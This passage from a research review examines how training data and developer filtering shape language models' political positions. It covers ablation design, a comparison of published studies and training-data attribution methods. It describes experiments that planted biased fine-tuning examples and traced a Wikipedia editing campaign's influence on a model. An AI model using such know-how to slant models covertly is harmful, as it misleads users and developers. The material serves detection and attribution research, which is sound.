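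A neutral control needs several runs too. When Kamal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, the compressed version's social score moved 3.8 points one way and the uncompressed version's moved 4.1 points the other way. They used three seeds on another dataset, but compared only the quality of the models' summaries, not their political scores. Falcon's score on one standard measure of summary quality was 0.20 with one seed and more than 0.46 with the other two.

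### Doses, tests, later training and model size

If slanted text causes a lean, more of it should usually cause a larger lean. A dose-response check tests this by training models on datasets of the same size in which, say, 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the articles are slanted. This helps rule out the possibility that a difference between a single pair of models arose by chance.

Yahia and colleagues examined a series like this, in which DCLM-Baseline gradually replaced another corpus, Dolma 1.7. The StereoSet scores were 60.97%, 61.82%, 61.40%, 63.49% and 61.92%. The researchers describe the pattern as non-monotonic (neither rising nor falling steadily). But the peak, at 75% DCLM-Baseline, is only 1.57 points above the final score, and the standard deviation between seeds on StereoSet was 0.84 points. Two single runs could easily differ that much by chance, so these five scores don't establish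 the shape of the relationship.

A real cause can also fail the dose-response check. With the panels of 101 raters described earlier, raising the share who favour the carbon tax from 60% to 90% would barely change the labels, because the supporting answer already wins almost every vote. The effect would appear only at doses closer to an even split, so researchers should test those before they decide that the dose doesn't matter.

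Researchers also need several tests, because a change in the data can affect how a model responds to one test without changing its political position. For example, removing Reddit from Dolma 1.7 moved the scores for racial stereotypes in opposite directions on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. A political ablation could combine a questionnaire with free text that human readers judge. Researchers should choose the tests before they see the results, since someone who tries ten will probably find one where the score changed.

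The ablation must also show that the effect lasts through post-training. A filter might change a base model's position, but later training could erase the change before anyone uses the model. Researchers can check by giving the models in every condition the same post-training and testing them again. They should do this even if the base models show no difference, because post-training can bring out a difference that the first test missed.

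In the OLMo 2 models, stereotypes mostly appeared early and persisted. The one-billion-parameter version acquired most of its bias in about the first 7% of pretraining, and its overall score changed little through midtraining and post-training. This makes it more plausible that an effect of filtering could survive later training. But the stereotype tests compare the probabilities of whole sentences, and a model can keep rating the same sentences as more probable while learning to give users different answers. The Chinese state media experiment by Waight and colleagues is closer to what a political ablation needs, because the slant remained after post-training.

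Researchers should repeat the experiment on models of more than one size. Small models need little enough compute for many runs, but an effect in a small model may shrink or grow in a larger commercial one. For example, swapping encyclopedias had a smaller effect in the larger Qwen model, while the difference in values between Llama and Gemma generally grew with size. Two sizes are enough to show that an effect isn't unique to one model, but predicting what would happen in a much larger one takes at least three or four.

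### How the published experiments compare

The table shows whether six experiments meet these requirements. It omits the requirement to name a baseline because all six do. "Partly" in the row for matched swaps means the datasets were equal in some respects, such as the amount of text or the type of task, but not in others.

| | Yahia and colleagues | Itzhak and colleagues | Christian and colleagues | Bhatia and colleagues | Kamal and colleagues | Elbouanani and colleagues |
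|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Stereotypes | Cognitive biases | Values in reward models | Political stance | Political test scores | Receptiveness to users |
| Matched swap | Partly | No | No | Yes, for labels | Partly | Partly |
| Crossed design | Filter and corpus | Base model and SFT data | Base model and preference data | Base model and SFT data | Chat model and fine-tuning data | No |
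| Runs per condition | 1 | 3 | 1 | Not reported | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral control | Not needed | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Several doses | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Several instruments | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Later training | No | No | Yes | Yes, for SFT | No | No |
| Several sizes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, for Llama | Yes |

The entries for Yahia and colleagues cover only their comparison of data recipes. The models in that comparison needed no neutral control because each was pretrained from scratch. Christian and colleagues get credit for later training because they followed differences between base models through reward-model training, although they trained only one size from each family.

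The most useful study would vary a filter and the text it selects from independently and measure the resulting models' political positions, but no study in the table does both. Only Yahia and colleagues varied the filter and the text this way, and they didn't measure politics. The studies that did measure politics started from already pretrained models, so they can show that post-training data matter but can't compare the influence of the web with that of filtering.

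Repeated runs are also rare. Törnberg and colleagues, whose study is not in the table, ran their main experiment with simulated Democratic and Republican raters five times on each model, which makes it one of the stronger political experiments in this respect. The table also omits Ceron and colleagues and the study of international conflicts, *It's the humans, not the data*, because they examined models trained by others without changing the data.

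A full experiment would be expensive but feasible. Two crawls, two doses of the filter, three seeds and three model sizes make 36 pretraining runs, and five doses would make 90. A cheaper first step would be to give the 25 models that Yahia and colleagues used the same post-training and test their political positions. With one run per recipe, this could find only large effects, but it would show which filters are worth testing in a full experiment.

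### When there are only a few developers

Some claims are about developers in general, for example that companies move their models towards the politics of their home country. The sample size is then the number of developers, however many questions each model answers. If $n$ developers' models answer $m$ questions each, the variance of the average shift is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{nm}$$

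where $\sigma_d$ is how much the true shift varies between developers and $\sigma_q$ is how much the measurements vary between questions. Asking more questions reduces only the second term.

In Bladon and Bent's study of international conflicts, the models shifted towards the home side by an average of 1.16 in log-odds. The 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 2.18, or from almost no shift to a very large one. With only seven developers in the study, thousands more stories about border disputes would hardly narrow it.

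A simple count of directions has even less statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect). With five developers, even a unanimous result would occur by chance one time in sixteen, which is too often to meet the usual 5% standard. With seven, only a unanimous result meets it. If each developer had an 80% chance of moving its model towards home, all seven would do so only 21% of the time, so the study would usually miss the effect. It would take about 20 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

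There may not be 20 independent developers to study, because two companies that share training recipes and model outputs can provide little more information than one. Researchers also can't assign companies to countries at random. A Chinese company differs from an American one in the languages it emphasises and the laws it must follow, as well as in its staff's politics.

An experiment can treat each training run, rather than each developer, as the unit of analysis. Researchers could apply several developers' published recipes to the same base model, repeating each as often as their budget allows. This would show how each recipe changes the model's political positions, and a few runs might be enough if the effects are large. To draw conclusions about developers in general, though, researchers would still need recipes from many of them, and the largest companies rarely publish theirs.

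### From a cause to a developer's values

An ablation that meets every requirement could show that the new filter caused the shift of 0.3 on the carbon tax. Determining whether the developer knew about the shift or wanted it would require evidence from the company.

The most informative evidence would be a choice between alternatives. Suppose the company tested two filters before release and recorded a political score for each. If they were equally good at everything else and the company chose the one that increased support for the tax, we have some reason to think it wanted the increase. If the chosen filter also gave much better results in mathematics and coding, the company may have chosen it for those results and only accepted the political shift.

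## Tracing a position to particular training documents

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training documents contributed to a finished model's output, such as a chatbot's statement of support for a carbon tax. Corpus-level correlations like those of Ceron and colleagues can't do this. Attribution is meant to make retraining the model unnecessary, since few people who want to explain such an output can afford to retrain it.

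The notation in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) covers most of these methods. Each document $i$ that the developer could have used has a weight $w_i$, which is 0 if the developer leaves it out and 1 if the model trains on it once. The function $f(w)$ is a number measured on the model trained with these weights. An attribution method predicts $f(w)$ for other values of $w$ without retraining the model. For the carbon tax, $f$ could be the log-odds of a supporting answer over an opposing one. Most published tests instead use the loss on a piece of text, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Like perplexity, loss doesn't show which position a model takes.

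### How the methods work

Keyword search is the simplest method. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. If a chatbot repeats a distinctive phrase from a think tank's report, a search will probably find the report. But a match doesn't show that the model learned anything from that document. Keyword search also can't reliably separate pages against a carbon tax from pages in favour, because both use mostly the same words.

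Influence functions estimate how much worse the model would predict a text $z'$ if it had trained without document $z$. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the score as

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(z',\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\theta^*$ stands for the finished model's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss on $z$ fastest, so training on $z$ moves them the opposite way. If the gradients for $z$ and $z'$ point in similar directions, training on one text also improves the model's prediction of the other. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where the curve is steep, the rest of the data hold the parameters in place and a single document can't move them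 far, so multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks that part of the score. A positive score means that removing $z$ would make the model worse at predicting $z'$.

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers approximate it with methods such as K-FAC and TrackStar. The crudest method, gradient similarity, leaves out $H$.

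MAGIC avoids these approximations by differentiating through the whole training run. It works backwards from the finished model to calculate how $f$ would respond to a tiny change in each document's weight. To predict the effect of removing a group of documents, it adds up their individual effects. Ilyas and Engstrom checked the predictions by repeatedly fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, each time leaving out a random 1% of the examples. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as the share removed rose towards 20%.

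The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, but one calculation covers every group of documents, so it saves compute if researchers want to test many groups rather than make a single comparison. Each new output normally needs its own calculation, but one calculation can also trace any weighted sum of outputs, which Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) make use of in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. A model's average log-odds on 100 political questions is such a sum, so tracing it should take about as much compute as tracing one answer.

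Methods that need less computation follow the training run approximately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that these methods usually assume a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use. Correcting this helped, but on a one-billion-parameter Llama model the estimates still correlated with the results of actual retraining at between 0.28 and 0.67, depending on the learning rate.

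A different approach, called datamodels, trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a formula that predicts a model's output from which documents were in its subset. If every document is in half of the subsets, its estimated effect is roughly the average output with it minus the average without it. With $m$ models whose outputs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. If $\sigma$ is 0.05 on the stance scale, reducing the standard error to half the effect would take 40,000 models for a document that changes the score by 0.001, but only 16 for a news outlet whose articles together change it by 0.05. The method is therefore much more practical for whole sources than for single documents.

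### Whether they find the right documents

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on cases where they knew which sentences mattered. They trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so that the right answer depended on the removed sentences. Then they checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for each question were among those removed.

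The results varied a lot. For one pattern, as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences were correct. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", the best influence method reached only 30%, while keyword search got every one right. For facts, the best result was 35%, which is far better than chance with a pool of five million sentences, but most of the top ten still did not state the fact. In one model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

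Some of those sentences may have helped. After the researchers removed the supporting sentences, the models still reproduced more than half of the facts they had learned, so either the filter missed some supporting sentences or the models inferred the facts from other text. The experiment used one training run per condition and no political questions.

The researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the correct answer minus their influence on an incorrect one. For two of the four grammatical patterns, they needed this contrast to find the right sentences. A political test would need it too. If the test didn't compare "the country should adopt a carbon tax" with "the country should not adopt a carbon tax", the top documents might just be about carbon taxes, whatever position they take.

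The format of a question can also mislead these methods. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote five sets of questions in seven answer formats and compared the gradients. Gradients for different subjects in the same type of format had a similarity of about 0.4, while gradients for the same questions in different types of format had a similarity near zero. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS, a method that uses gradient similarity to choose fine-tuning data, picked examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. Tracing a model's Political Compass answers this way might mostly turn up other multiple-choice questions. *Concept Influence* (2026) proposes tracing the model's internal representation of a trait instead of a particular answer, which might reduce this problem.

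The result can also depend on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. It tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. The predictions were consistently more than 75% correct only between methods of the same kind, such as two that use gradients. Between different kinds, they were mostly less than 65% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The test measured whether methods agree, not whether they are right, so one kind could still be right. But Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim. Both sides in a dispute over a chatbot's politics would have a reason to do that.

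### Planted opinions and Wikipedia edits

Even a good method can rate a document as important in one training run and irrelevant in the next. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by treating influence as a hypothesis test, which measures how easily someone could tell from a model's results whether it had trained on the document. If the results with and without the document form two bell curves of equal width, the influence is $\mu$, the distance between their centres in standard deviations. At $\mu=2$, the best guess is right 84% of the time. A document that shifts a stance score by 0.001 when runs vary by 0.05 has a $\mu$ of 0.02, and the best guess is right 50.4% of the time. By this definition, hardly any single web page has much influence on a model's politics.

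Panda and colleagues estimate $\mu$ from gradients collected during training, so they don't have to retrain the model hundreds of times. To test the method, they added 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden, and 50 with a negative slant on abortion, to LIMA, a clean set of about 1,000 examples. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the combined data. Negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. More than 60% of the planted Biden examples were in the top fifth of the influence ranking, compared with 44% for another method, LESS, and the 20% expected by chance. The scores also varied much less between training runs than those of LESS.

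This is one of the few attribution tests with an openly political target, and the method does improve on LESS. But only about 30 of the more than 200 examples in the top fifth were the planted Biden ones, so someone cleaning the data would have to read the whole fifth and would still miss more than a third of the bias. The test was also easier than tracing ordinary political text in a web crawl, because the planted examples shared a subject and a slant and made up nearly a tenth of the data.

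In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied a real campaign in which volunteers called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages, adding sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurant chains, politicians and similar subjects. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 of the edited sections and 118 random Wikipedia passages, then used MAGIC to estimate which of these documents most influenced its predictions. For queries about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were all volunteers' edits in each of five training runs. For other queries about the same companies and people, only four to six of the top ten were edits, about what chance would give.

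The experiment doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the edits already shape how leading chatbots handle animal welfare. The random passages were about other subjects, so any text on animal welfare would probably have ranked above them, regardless of its author or argument. The researchers acknowledge that they measured how well the model predicts text, not what a chatbot would say. In a separate fine-tuning test, the model's perplexity on animal welfare text was 32% lower after training on the edits than after training on the random passages, but the model seems to have been tested on the same edits it trained on. One of the three researchers also belongs to the group that made the edits.

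Their weakest argument is about scale. They estimate that the edits' effect would be only two to five times smaller in a leading model, partly because developers give Wikipedia extra weight. But the edits made up half of the training documents in the experiment. If each section has 300 tokens and appears nine times in a training run of 15 trillion tokens, the edits make up about one token in 47 million. Related text elsewhere on the web may reinforce them, but then the effect isn't due to the edits alone.

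A companion study, *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), measured stance more directly, using 50 pairs of answers that had nearly the same vocabulary but reached different conclusions about animal welfare. Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned the same small Llama model on sets of 100 short passages about animals and checked which answers it preferred. Passages that stated things with certainty left the model more favourable to animal welfare than tentative ones did. But most of the fine-tuned versions were less favourable than the original model, though all had trained on text about animal welfare. A document can therefore help a model predict text on a subject and still weaken the position its author wanted to promote. Brazilek and Dunn had first tried to trace the effect to single documents with MAGIC and TrackStar, but the scores were too unstable when the passages differed so little.

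### Why positions are harder to trace than facts

Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns and facts that a model could plausibly learn from particular sentences, which usually isn't true of a political position. One sentence can state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, but a model's support for a carbon tax may come from economics textbooks, news reports, arguments about pollution and the general tone of writing about government. If 400,000 documents each add 0.000001 to the stance score, together they add 0.4, and the ten most influential ones explain almost none of it. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) notes that removing one example among billions is unlikely to change a model's outputs detectably.

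Some of the contributing documents may not mention politics. In the earlier example of a model that learned to write like a policy briefing, examples about spreadsheets and cooking changed its stance on the tax. An accurate attribution method should give those examples high scores, but a faulty method that responds only to format would too, so we can't tell whether a method is accurate just by reading the documents it scores highest.

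Adding up the scores of many documents can misjudge their combined effect. The standard group estimate is such a sum, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains. Suppose a model learns an argument for the carbon tax after seeing it in three documents, and its training data contain a hundred. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero and the sum is zero too, even though removing all hundred would remove the argument. The sum can also be too high if documents reinforce each other, as the skewed text and skewed raters did in the previous section.

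Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested summed influence estimates on groups of up to 25% of the training data. The sums ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the actual effects, but usually understated their size. This is encouraging if the aim is only to find which of several sources matters most. However, the models were simple classifiers for tasks like spam detection, and the paper shows that the pattern need not hold in general. MAGIC's best results are for random groups, and may not carry over to the left-leaning documents in a corpus, which have a lot in common.

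### A document's influence and a decision's influence

Even a perfect attribution method wouldn't settle whether the developer or the web was responsible for a model's political position. It could show that a document influenced the model's position, but not whether a curator's decision put that document in the training data.

Take a training set with 600 pages for a carbon tax and 400 against, where each page moves the stance score by 0.001 towards its own side. Attribution correctly finds that the pages raise the score by 0.2 overall. Now consider two ways the developer could have arrived at this set:

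| | Pages available | Pages kept by the filter | Kept by random deletion | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 1,000 for, 1,000 against | 600 for, 400 against | 500 for, 500 against | +0.2 |
| Second developer | 1,200 for, 800 against | 600 for, 400 against | 600 for, 400 against | 0 |

Suppose two developers train identical models on the same pages, and each page has the same influence on both models. The first developer's filter created the models' political lean by selecting pages from a crawl that had none, while the second developer's filter preserved a lean already in the crawl. These cases can't be distinguished by examining the finished models or their training data, only by comparing the training data with the pool of pages before filtering.

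In the notation from the start of this section, let $w^C$ be the weights the developer chose, $w^0$ the weights under a baseline such as random deletion, and $a_i$ the effect on the score of giving document $i$ one more unit of weight. If effects did add up, the decision's influence would be

$$f(w^C)-f(w^0)\approx\sum_i a_i\,(w^C_i-w^0_i)$$

The sum runs over the whole pool, including the pages the filter rejected. A document with a large $a_i$ adds nothing to it if the baseline would have included that document anyway, and a rejected document can matter as much as one the model trained on. Influence functions can roughly score rejected pages, because anyone who has the model can compute a gradient for any text. But developers like Olmo 3's discard most of a crawl, and no published test shows that these estimates are accurate for a change that large. The estimates are more useful for choosing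 which decisions to test by retraining.

An easier first step is to label random samples of the pool and of the kept pages for political stance. If both samples have the same mix of stances, the filter probably didn't create the lean by favouring one side, though it could still have changed the model's politics by favouring certain topics or styles. This requires access to the pool, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

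Both outside writers and developers can be responsible for a document's influence, as with the Wikipedia edits. Volunteers wrote the text, but according to Brazilek and colleagues, the makers of the Pile gave Wikipedia about three times its ordinary weight. To find the effect of that decision, researchers would have to compare triple weight with ordinary weight for all of Wikipedia, including the articles that favor the opposite position.

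In post-training, the alternatives a developer rejected may never have existed as web pages. If a developer commissions an answer in favour of the carbon tax, the relevant alternatives are the other answers it could have commissioned to the same question. For a preference label, which marks one of two answers as better, the alternative is the same pair with the label reversed.
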